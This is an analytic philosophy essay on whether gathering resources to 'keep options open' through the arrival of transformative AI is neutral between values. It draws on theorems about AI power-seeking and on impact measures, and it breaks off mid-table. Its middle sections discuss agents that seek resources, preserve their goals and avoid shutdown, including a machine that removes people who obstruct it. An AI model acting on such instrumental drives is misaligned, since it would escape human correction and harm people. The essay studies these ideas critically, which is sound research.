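# Does the Usefulness of Resources for Almost Any Goal Make Preserving Options Neutral Between Values?

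## The argument that gathering resources favours no particular values

Option preservation is the policy of keeping many futures reachable now and deciding later which to pursue. Some philosophers recommend it for humanity as a whole, especially for the years in which very capable AI systems arrive. It appeals to them because people who disagree about what is ultimately worth having can all accept it, since none of them has to give way yet. Critics object that keeping options open mostly means gathering resources and control, which already favours some values over others. One answer, the usefulness reply, is that resources help with almost any goal, so whoever secures them has prejudged very little. How far this reply succeeds depends a good deal on what one means by a neutral act.

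### Goals, means and options

A school-leaver who cannot decide between nursing and carpentry takes a job for a year and saves the wages. The money is an instrumental goal, something a person wants as a means to something else. A final goal is something a person values for its own sake, such as relieving suffering, making beautiful things or having an easy life. The school-leaver can tell that savings will help without knowing which final goal they have, because nursing college and an apprenticeship both cost money. The thesis of instrumental convergence is the general claim that some means, such as resources, serve a wide range of final goals. Resources are things with many uses, such as matter, energy, wealth, computing power and territory. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes one chooses, and resources are one source of it.

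Waiting can itself be valuable. Suppose each career has an even chance of being the right one, and that the right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Choosing today is then worth 50 on average. If a year's delay loses 10 but shows the school-leaver which career is right, waiting is worth 90. The extra 40 is the option value of waiting, net of the loss from delay. It exists only because the school-leaver learns something during the year and both careers are still available at the end of it. If either condition failed, waiting would be worse than choosing today.

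### Leaving ultimate values until later

The case for treating humanity like the school-leaver begins with how little people know about what to aim for. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argued that people should act as though they had almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, because much moral progress may lie ahead and they still have much to learn about what is physically possible. The historical record also gives reason for doubt, as many of the ideal societies that philosophers and novelists since Plato have confidently described now look dreadful.

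Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as deeply as industrialisation did, makes the question of timing more pressing. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, warned that people could use advanced AI to enforce commitments indefinitely. A mistaken choice of values, made at the wrong moment, might then be permanent. AI might also reduce what is lost by waiting. If AI systems can do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time, reflection, the process by which people or societies examine and revise their values before acting on them, need not take centuries.

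The best-known statement of the argument is an older one, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that looked best but was in fact dismally flawed. He concludes that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims have reason to protect, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, which he says has "a great option value". The best way to realise that value, he argues, is to ensure that there will be a later humanity with "great powers and a propensity to use them wisely".

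Bostrom broke this down into four conditions:

1. far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgment;
2. far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination;
3. far greater technological capabilities and physical resources;
4. values that have not become corrupt along the way, and have improved if possible.

Coordination, technology and resources widen the set of options. Intelligence and judgment help people foresee where each option leads, and sound values make them more likely to want to pick a good one. Bostrom warned that a civilisation may destroy itself if it acquires some technologies before it has enough insight and coordination, and he did not conclude that more of everything is always better.

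In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) turned the idea into a goal for society during the arrival of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. MacAskill calls this goal "viatopia", an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. A footnote defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today. MacAskill compares viatopia to a teenager's education, which keeps careers open, and to high ground, which lost travellers can sensibly climb before they know which way to walk.

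MacAskill described what a viatopia would contain by adapting an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods" are things a rational person is presumed to want whatever else they want. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things a society benefits from whatever future its people aim for. His provisional list has five: material abundance, scientific knowledge together with technological capability, the ability to coordinate so as to avoid war and other wasteful competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

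A separate list then gives conditions that help a society steer well. A wide variety of futures should remain possible. People should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, collective deliberation should favour better arguments over time, and decision procedures should help people achieve what they value. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

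MacAskill describes the goods on the first list as useful whatever people are aiming at, but he makes no such claim for the conditions on the second, which include keeping options open. That claim would be hard to defend, because a person already certain of a religious or political truth gains nothing from the survival of rival futures and may see organised reflection as a threat. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems of AI, raised the related difficulty that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. So the usefulness of resources can show at most that the first list is neutral, not that the whole of viatopia is.

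The argument would still give a good answer to another commenter, David Mathers, who asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If some means serve nearly every end, people can recognise those means without knowing the end.

### The objection, and the reply to it

Critics of option preservation focus on what the policy has people do. Bostrom's third condition requires more technology and more physical resources, and Bostrom also describes a track on which humanity will "eventually garner most of the attainable cosmic resources". Material abundance is first on MacAskill's list. The critics say that, despite its modest language, the policy amounts to acquiring resources and power first and announcing their purpose afterwards. Somebody has to hold them in the meantime, and Mathers noticed that MacAskill's essay contains nothing about the concentration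 of power or wealth, which one would expect a society to need to avoid. MacAskill did discuss a version of this worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, saying that society may hand more and more decisions to AI systems with wide discretion while a handful of companies decide how those systems use that discretion.

The objection doesn't apply to everything done in the name of option preservation, because some of it involves restraint rather than gathering resources. Forethought recommends delaying large-scale extraction and settlement in space, and writing expiry dates into major new laws and institutions. The precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements and opened negotiations on permanent ones five years later. Making the first agreements provisional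 helped to bring in countries other than the United States.

But restraint often needs strength behind it. One of Forethought's proposals for slowing a runaway acceleration in AI is to make sure that the leading country, or coalition, is far enough ahead to be able to afford a pause. Forethought itself notes the strong risk that such plans end with one extremely powerful entity. The critics are right, then, about a large part of the policy. That part needs a defence, and the usefulness reply is an attempt at one:

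1. Resources help almost any final goal.
2. So securing resources sets back almost no final goal.
3. So securing resources is neutral between values.

Step 1 has considerable support. The school-leaver's savings illustrate it, and researchers have since proved theorems that make parts of it precise. The move to step 2 is less secure than it looks, because step 1 is about how resources help whoever holds them. Timber in a carpenter's shed helps the carpenter make more furniture, but it doesn't help the boat-builder next door who needed the same timber. Step 2 requires the further assumption that the holder might still adopt any of the values in question.

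Advocates of option preservation suppose that the holder of resources, either humanity or an AI system acting for it, has not yet decided on its aims. Such a holder has what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls flexible influence, which is influence over the future that it can decide how to use later. This supposition is reasonable for one undecided agent, but much less so for a world in which states, companies and movements with settled aims gather most of the resources.

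### Three tests of neutrality

Step 3 depends on what "neutral" means. A policy can favour particular values even if the people behind it are not trying to promote any. The political theorist Alan Patten gives an example in *Liberal Neutrality*. Legislators establish the majority religion as the official one, with no view on whether it is true, because they want only the social benefits of a state that most citizens regard as legitimate. The policy still favours that religion. So even if people gathering resources do not intend to promote any particular value, it makes sense to look at the effects, and there are at least three ways to judge whether those are neutral.

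- **All-gain test.** An act is neutral if no value has worse prospects of being realised after it than before.
- **Equal-gain test.** An act is neutral if it improves the prospects of every value by the same amount.
- **Unchanged-shares test.** An act is neutral if each value has the same share of influence over the future after it as before.

Despite its name, the all-gain test does not require that every value gains, only that none loses.

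An example with two values shows how much these differ. Expanders want as many people as possible to live good lives, and archivists want a complete and lasting record of the Earth's history. There are 100 units of resources within reach. Expanders could use all of them, so each unit takes them one per cent of the way to their ideal. Archivists need only 50, so each unit takes them two per cent of the way. Each party starts with 10 units, which puts expanders at 10 per cent and archivists at 20. An expedition then brings back 60 more units. Suppose that influence over the future is proportional to units held.

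| Division of the 60 new units | Expanders' prospects | Archivists' prospects | Shares of influence afterwards | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to expanders, 10 to archivists | 10% to 60% | 20% to 40% | 75% and 25% | All-gain only |
| 30 to each | 10% to 40% | 20% to 80% | 50% and 50% | All-gain, unchanged-shares |
| 40 to expanders, 20 to archivists | 10% to 50% | 20% to 60% | 62.5% and 37.5% | All-gain, equal-gain |

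The top row matters most for the usefulness reply. Archivists are twice as well placed as they were, so they have no complaint under the all-gain test. But expanders have gained 50 points while archivists have gained 20, and the archivists' share of influence has fallen from a half to a quarter. If the two parties later have a dispute that only one can win, the archivists will be in a worse position than if the expedition had never sailed. Asking for neutrality in every sense at once would not solve this, because no division of the 60 units passes both of the stricter tests.

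Even if steps 1 and 2 are entirely true, they show only that almost every value passes the all-gain test. Resources could help every value without helping them all equally, let alone keeping their shares the same. Forethought describes a case where shares would change. The first country or company to seize the unclaimed resources of the solar system could gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could then outgrow and dominate all the others without violence, and they might lose nothing they already owned.

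There is a reasonable case for accepting the all-gain test anyway. MacAskill credits the futurist Eric Drexler with the idea of "Paretopia", that AI could create such abundance that everyone gets vastly more of what they want by cooperating. On this view, securing the abundance and some share of it matters far more to most people than getting a large share. This is persuasive for wants that a moderate amount of resources can satisfy, and the archivists, who need only 50 units, are close to being an example. It is less persuasive for people whose values concern what everybody does, such as those who want a practice to end everywhere. They need a say over the part of the future that others control, and receiving extra resources may leave them with less say.

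The equal-gain test is the closest of the three to what some political philosophers mean by neutrality. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, defends the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, on which a neutral party helps or hinders the sides "to an equal degree". Raz did not think such neutrality was always fair, and used an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore to show why. A father who helps two quarrelling children equally ensures that the older and stronger one wins, just as he would by staying out of it. Resource gathering that helped every value equally could still leave the weaker values certain to lose.

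Raz also drew a distinction that bears directly on an undecided humanity. One kind of neutrality concerns people's chances of realising the values they already have. A wider kind also covers how likely they are to adopt one set of values rather than another. Iwasa reports the reply of Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, that the wider kind is an impossible and unnecessary burden for a liberal state. Whatever the merits of that for states, an advocate of option preservation cannot say the same, because the whole plan is to choose values later. For an agent that has yet to choose, a value's prospects are roughly a product:

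prospects = chance that the agent chooses the value × degree to which the agent could then realise it

The usefulness of resources affects only the second factor, how fully humanity could realise a way of life. Suppose a life of simple contemplation has a 10 per cent chance of being humanity's eventual choice, and humanity could at present realise 40 per cent of it. The product is 4 per cent. Now suppose a long period of accumulation doubles the second figure to 80 per cent but makes people less drawn to contemplation, so that the first falls to 4 per cent. The product is then 3.2 per cent. Accumulation has worsened the prospects of contemplation, even though resources are as useful for it as step 1 claims.

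So the reply can fail even on the all-gain test, in three kinds of case. Acquiring resources sets back some values, as when a mining fleet arrives on a planet that someone believed people should never touch. Merely having resources sets back others, because some communities believe a good life is one lived without certain powers, however those powers are used. And sometimes the way people gather resources determines which values last, either because a race favours whoever grows fastest or because the gatherers' own values change, as a year on good wages might change what the school-leaver thinks of a nurse's pay. Bostrom's fourth condition, that values should not become corrupt on the way to greater capability, guards against the last of these dangers, and a society does not meet it simply by becoming richer.

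## What the theorems prove about "almost any goal"

The claim that resources help almost any final goal began as a warning about machines. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek survival, self-improvement, resources and the preservation of their own goals, whatever other goals they had. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) gives Bostrom's list as self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Bostrom claimed that attaining any of these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A machine whose only goal was to compute the digits of pi would still have reason to acquire unlimited resources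 and to remove any people who threatened its work.

Defenders of option preservation need only the first half of this, that resources would serve nearly every goal, because they are not predicting what a machine will do. But neither Omohundro nor Bostrom defined "a wide range" exactly. Later writers did, and their definitions differ in ways that matter for neutrality.

### Three outcomes

Suppose a traveller must choose between two roads and can't turn back. One road leads only to outcome A. The other leads to a later choice between B and C. Each outcome comes first in two of the six possible rankings without ties, so the second road is better under four of them. If all six rankings are equally likely, the second road has a two-thirds chance of being better. With n outcomes on the second road and one on the first, that chance is n/(n + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine outcomes and 99 per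 cent for ninety-nine.

This is why "almost any goal" is a reasonable phrase. But the rankings that lose out are exactly those that put A first, so anyone can name them in advance. Suppose A is "leave the planet alone" and the second road leads to nine ways of using it. Then 90 per cent of rankings favour opening the planet to use, and everybody whose highest value is leaving it alone is in the other 10 per cent. Replacing nine uses with 999 makes their rankings a smaller share of the possible ones but doesn't reduce their loss, so the policy fails the all-gain test however large n becomes.

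If the second road also kept A open, no ranking would do worse and two thirds would do better. Advocates of option preservation usually picture this case, in which the richer position contains everything the poorer one did and more. When a position contains more options but leaves out one that the other had, some rankings always do worse.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite number of states, and each action leads to further states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as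 much discounted reward as possible.

They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best achievable total from s − reward for s itself]

Subtracting the reward for s leaves out what the agent gets just for starting there, which it can't influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

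In their main example, the agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can settle. The left-hand room has one, plus another that the agent can only pass through. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right-hand room has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand room is in between, at about 0.58 for an agent that gives the distant future almost full weight.

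Such averages depend on which reward functions go into them, so Turner and colleagues added an argument from symmetry. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right better. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, and the right-hand room also has an extra option. So among all the reshufflings of any reward function, at least as many favour going right as going left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the right-hand room cannot lose.

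For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, similar reasoning shows that most reshufflings favour the part of the environment with more places to settle. Shutdown is a single place, so most favour avoiding it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the guaranteed proportion in the example from a half to three quarters, the value of n/(n + 1) for three alternatives. They suggested that in the game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

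These theorems are about keeping options, which isn't always the same as gathering resources. Turner and colleagues mention a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase straight away removes options, so optimal policies tend to leave it intact. This supports restrained ways of preserving options, such as delaying the settlement of space. The paper discusses resources only in a conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate them to the detriment of others.

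A more powerful position also does not always suit more goals. In one environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, going north leads to a position with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. But north is the better move for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. The northern route also leads to everything available to the north-east, but for most goals it is a detour. A civilisation takes the same sort of detour if it spends a thousand years gathering resources and then does what it could have done at the start.

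An option also counts only if the agent could find it. In the paper's example, some policy would have the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

### Whether random goals favour resources

Gallow put Bostrom's list to a more direct test, by asking what a superintelligent agent called Sia would choose if its desires were a random draw. A "world" here is a complete course of history, and Sia's desires give each world a number. The draw has no bias towards any world, is as likely to land above the average as the same distance below it, and is independent from one world to the next. Under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer any one act to any other as the reverse. With three or more acts, or several stages of choice, three biases appear:

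- **Less left to chance.** An act certain to produce one world is worth whatever that world is worth. An even gamble between two worlds is worth the average of two draws, which varies only about 71 per cent as widely if the draws follow a bell curve. Acts whose value varies more widely are more often the best of three or more, and more often the worst.
- **Keeping present desires.** If Sia keeps its desires, it can later pick whichever available outcome it now likes best. Different desires might pick another.
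- **More choices later.** Each day Sia can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Waiting is usually better, because the first prize would have to beat all the rest. This is the example of the two roads again, with more outcomes.

Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources, nor towards survival, better technology or cognitive enhancement. New technology often makes the future harder to predict, so the bias against chance may make Sia less likely to pursue it. The bias towards later choices doesn't always favour safety. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, Sia will tend to play, because more plans begin that way. The biases can also be slight. In Gallow's illustration of the bias against chance, Sia chose among three acts with probabilities of about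 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft posted for comment, Gallow considered the objection that comparing single acts leaves out the later stages at which resources become useful, and replied that the result extends to whole plans. An agent that settles on a plan and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

The commenter answered that this was still the wrong comparison, and gave an example of two plans with a million steps each. One plan makes a small change to the world at every step. The other uses its first step to develop technology that makes the remaining 999,999 changes ten times as large. Each plan may be equally likely to turn out better than the other, but nearly all the best plans may still begin with technology.

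The commenter is right that the first step is what matters, but whether technology is a good first step depends on Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose that the value of each complete history is drawn independently and that technology doesn't change the number of later actions. Then the same number of histories follow each first step, and every first step is equally likely to lead to the best history. Technology has an advantage only if similar histories have similar values, because larger changes then reach more distant histories, which might be much better. Several commenters rightly thought this far more realistic than independence. The usefulness of resources therefore follows from ignorance about goals only when combined with an assumption about what goals are like.

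### When more power helps every goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines what is true in instrumental convergence under weaker assumptions. An agent faces a decision tree, in which its choices alternate with chance events until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Each position offers the agent the set of lotteries it can bring about from there. A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

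Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing the utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. It must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change a function's probability. It must be regular, meaning that it excludes no region of possible functions. And it must assign zero probability to total indifference. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

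A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney tried four definitions of "more power".

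| Position X gives more power than Y if... | Kind of convergence | Can a goal do worse at X? |
|---|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others too (inclusion) | Strict | No, though some goals gain nothing |
| X extends Y's lotteries in every direction (interiority) | Absolute | No, and every goal gains |
| X would include Y's lotteries if some outcomes swapped labels | Weak | Yes |
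| X would extend Y's lotteries in every direction if some outcomes swapped labels | Strict | Yes |

The interiority result comes closest to proving that resources help any goal. Take the agent's favourite lottery at Y. Because X extends Y's lotteries in every direction, it offers one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more, which is an improvement unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent this kind of power insofar as they make it better at achieving any end, but adds that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". The case for free information is firmer, because the agent can always ignore what it learns, so its set of lotteries never shrinks.

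If resources worked exactly as in the ideal case, they would be useful to their owner for any goal, and the first step of the usefulness reply would not need the word "almost". But most real choices involve trade-offs. As Tarsney says, each action closes off something that another would have left open, so real options will rarely if ever stand in the relations of inclusion or interiority. The definitions based on swapping labels apply more widely, but they allow some goals to lose out.

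Extra options of that kind may not suit any additional goals. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more options, but anyone who prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 should go up and anyone with the opposite preference should go down, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

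### Positions that no measure of power can rank

Suppose one position gives access to outcomes A or B, and another to C or D. Neither set of outcomes includes the other. Swapping the labels A with C and B with D turns one position into the other, so the definitions that allow swapping treat them as equal. Each position includes the top outcome in half of all rankings. Let A and B be two ways of filling the galaxy with people, and C and D two ways of leaving it wild. A society that takes the first position keeps as many options as one that takes the second, but it loses everything that lovers of wilderness wanted. Adding a third way of filling the galaxy would make the first position better for three fifths of all rankings, but lovers of wilderness would be no better off.

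Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that a random agent tends to choose the more powerful one. The proof compares two positions. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get in each position.

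| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the first position, and agents that are hard to please prefer the second. A population made up entirely of one type satisfies symmetry but violates regularity, though regular distributions can come arbitrarily close to it. So the three conditions don't determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose, and any measure that ranks one above the other would be wrong for some populations.

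Something similar could happen with option preservation. One policy might guard against a few terrible futures while another improves the odds of a few superb ones. Which policy serves more values depends on whether most values are easy or hard to satisfy, so choosing between the policies partly means taking a side on that question.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery available from any other position, so no other position is better for a goal that concerns only outcomes. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Agents with a good chance of getting it are therefore more predictable than agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may require giving up other things they want, such as a quiet private life.

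The exception helps the usefulness reply less than it might seem to. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could get any topping by asking, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Near-absolute power held by someone who is undecided about their values is excellent for whichever value they eventually choose, but it doesn't protect anyone else's values.

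### Having resources and going after them

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflated. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. It also matters how far agents would go. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

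Thorstad criticizes the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe. That argument requires agents to pursue power to an extreme degree. The usefulness reply doesn't depend on such a prediction, so the criticism doesn't undermine its first step, that resources help. The problem is the next step, which infers that securing resources sets back almost no goal. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many things, but becoming one would take time that Gallow values more than the money. Whether acquiring a resource serves a person's goals depends on all of those goals, including any that acquiring it would damage.

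Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the related question of what acquiring resources is being compared with. On one leading account, an action promotes a goal only relative to some other action, by making success more likely than that other action would. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal when compared with acquiring none, but not when compared with acquiring moderate amounts. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop does as well with one dollar as with a million, and a person who wants to be middle class does better with a moderate sum.

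Bostrom's preferred examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, for which more resources might always be useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. Even for goals that are, trying to get extreme amounts of resources is harder than trying to get moderate amounts, and some of the ways it can fail are worse.

The first step of the usefulness reply therefore supports securing enough for many purposes much better than it supports securing as much as possible. An advocate of the larger ambition could answer that humanity's eventual goal might turn out to be open-ended, and that only vast resources would keep that possibility alive. This is a fair point, but it gives open-ended goals extra weight in deciding what to do now, and people with modest goals would help to pay for it. (How unevenly extra resources help different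 goals is a matter for measurement.)

### Possible goals and the values people hold

All these results rely on counting possible goals or averaging over them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" gives each reshuffled reward function equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a person who values helping an elderly woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers, the only other arrangement, makes robbery the better act, but nobody would conclude that this person is lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour a crime, but the person is hardly any more likely to commit one.

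The count also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Thorstad shows this with an environment called Dreamland, in which a large network of states replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can never leave this network and does harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the symmetry theorem implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

One could accept this, but then the danger that Turner and colleagues describe has an easy remedy, which is to offer machines a Dreamland. Or one could say that any sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them about equally, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want. The planet example has the same weakness. It counted nine uses of the planet and one way of leaving it alone, which gave 90 per cent in favour of use. If someone distinguished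 nine ways of leaving it alone, the figure would fall to 50 per cent, though neither the planet nor anyone's values had changed.

Human values are not a random sample of possible ones. People want health, safety, comfort and knowledge, all of which take resources, whereas a randomly drawn utility function might rank some meaningless arrangement of dust highest. So ordinary experience supports the claim that resources are widely useful better than the theorems do, and resources may be useful to a larger share of actual people than of random agents. But a value that is rare among possible rankings may be common among people. If three citizens in ten think that leaving the planet alone matters most, a policy that suits 90 per cent of possible rankings fails 30 per cent of the citizens.

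People who reflect begin from the values they have. So even if the values in question are those humanity will hold after long reflection, as an advocate of option preservation may reply, not knowing them is no reason to treat every conceivable value as equally likely. A commenter on Gallow's draft similarly said that the only non-arbitrary way to weight machines' goals is by how often the actual training process produces them. For humanity, the corresponding evidence would come from history and psychology.

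### Goals about how an outcome comes about

The other assumption is that goals concern only outcomes. Turner and colleagues' model assigns rewards to states, so an agent gets the same reward for reaching a state by honest work or by theft, unless the state itself records what happened. Tarsney's model assigns utilities to final outcomes. But people often care how an outcome comes about. They want to win without cheating, or to inherit a forest that nobody has ever cut down.

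Suppose an agent can have A now, or can gather resources first and then choose among A, B and C. If goals concern only the final outcome, gathering is at least as good for every ranking and better for the two thirds that put B or C first. Now suppose goals can also concern whether the agent gathered resources on the way. There are then four histories to rank: A without gathering, and A, B or C after gathering. Gathering is better for three quarters of the 24 possible rankings and worse for the quarter that put A without gathering first. Resources are as useful as before, and only what goals can be about has changed.

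The proportion again depends on how finely one divides the histories. With m histories that involve no gathering and n that do, gathering is better for n/(m + n) of all rankings. If m = n, the advantage disappears.

In Tarsney's framework the effect is more drastic. If part of every outcome is the act that led to it, two different acts never lead to the same outcome. The lotteries available after one act then cannot include those available after the other, let alone extend them in every direction. So neither of the definitions of power that left no losers can apply to a choice between two acts, though the definitions that involve swapping labels still can. Absolute power also becomes impossible, because an agent that has seized control of everything cannot bring about a history in which nobody ever did. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible whenever outcomes are divided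 finely enough.

Gallow's model allows for goals of this sort. In Gallow's "grand world" decisions, worlds differ according to which act Sia chooses, and Sia may have desires about that. For example, Sia might want to calculate digits of pi but prefer not to take time off to gather the means of calculating more. Gallow proved that for any available act, infinitely many desires make it the uniquely best one. If the desires are drawn at random and there are n acts, Sia chooses each act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or at least a quarter when there are three acts.

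Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power, and accepts that no goal could be absolutely convergent if such agents were possible. But someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. The two possibilities may roughly balance, so that agents are more likely than not to choose power. This is a sensible prediction about an unknown agent, but it doesn't make the policy neutral. People who dislike acquiring power are still worse off when their society pursues it, even if others enjoy it.

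Counting only goals about outcomes would favour people who care only about results. It would exclude many ordinary moral commitments about how things come about, such as keeping promises, respecting consent and not taking what belongs to others. A defender of the usefulness reply might still propose this restriction, with some justification. If any feature of an act can be part of a goal, then every act sets back some conceivable goal, and so does doing nothing, which means no policy could pass the all-gain test.

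It seems better to count only the commitments of this kind that people actually have, rather than every conceivable one. No theorem about possible goals can then establish that securing resources is neutral, because that depends on what people value and on what someone would have to do to get the resources.

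## Measuring whether help is equal

Resources can improve every value's prospects without improving them equally. The theorems on most goals concern only whether prospects improve, and would still hold if one value gained ten times as much as another. AI researchers have proposed ways to measure the size of these gains, originally to stop machines from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

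### The average size of the changes

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagined a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong goal. They can correct the goal later, but not if the robot has already wrecked the machinery. Nobody can list every such accident in advance, so the method has the robot preserve its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which can be chosen at random. The method is called Attainable Utility Preservation. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested, the agent maximises

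R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the agent's present state, a is an action it might take and ∅ is doing nothing. R(s, a) is the reward for the task the designers set. There are N other goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a now. The sum runs over all N goals, and λ sets how heavily the changes count. Because the changes are absolute values, the agent loses reward for becoming more able to achieve a goal as well as for becoming less able.

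The method penalises gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be switched off could hide in the factory without penalty, because staying on improves its prospects under nearly any goal. The method therefore discourages a general increase in ability, whereas the usefulness reply treats such an increase as harmless because it is general.

In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent some side effects. In SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, one was enough. On one SafeLife task, the agent disturbed less than half as much of the scenery as an ordinary agent and earned 11 per cent more reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that what an agent can attain under one goal tends to rise and fall with what it can attain under others. These results give some experimental support to the claim that resources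 are useful to all values. But they don't show that resources are equally useful, because the gains of two values can be perfectly correlated even if one always gains three times as much as the other.

### The spread of the gains

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts online as evhub, adapted the formula to measure equality. Hubinger's *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019) supposes that an AI system can be divided into an objective and a procedure for pursuing objectives. If the procedure were demonstrably neutral, overseers would need to check only the objective. The proposed measure is

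neutrality(f, Y) = standard deviation, over every y in Y, of [V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op)]

Y is a set of objectives and y is any one of them. The procedure f takes an objective y and produces f(y), a policy for pursuing it. V_y is the expected discounted value of a policy under objective y, and "no-op" is the policy of doing nothing. The expression in square brackets is therefore what y gains from the procedure. The standard deviation is the typical distance of these gains from their mean. Despite the measure's name, a higher number means less neutrality, and zero means every objective gains the same amount.

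Hubinger's first version kept the absolute value bars, and Turner pointed out that they don't belong there. With them, a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.2 would count as equal treatment.

Three cases with four values show what each number picks up. Prospects run from 0 to 1.

| Case | Gains | Mean gain | Average size of change | Spread | All-gain test | Equal-gain test |
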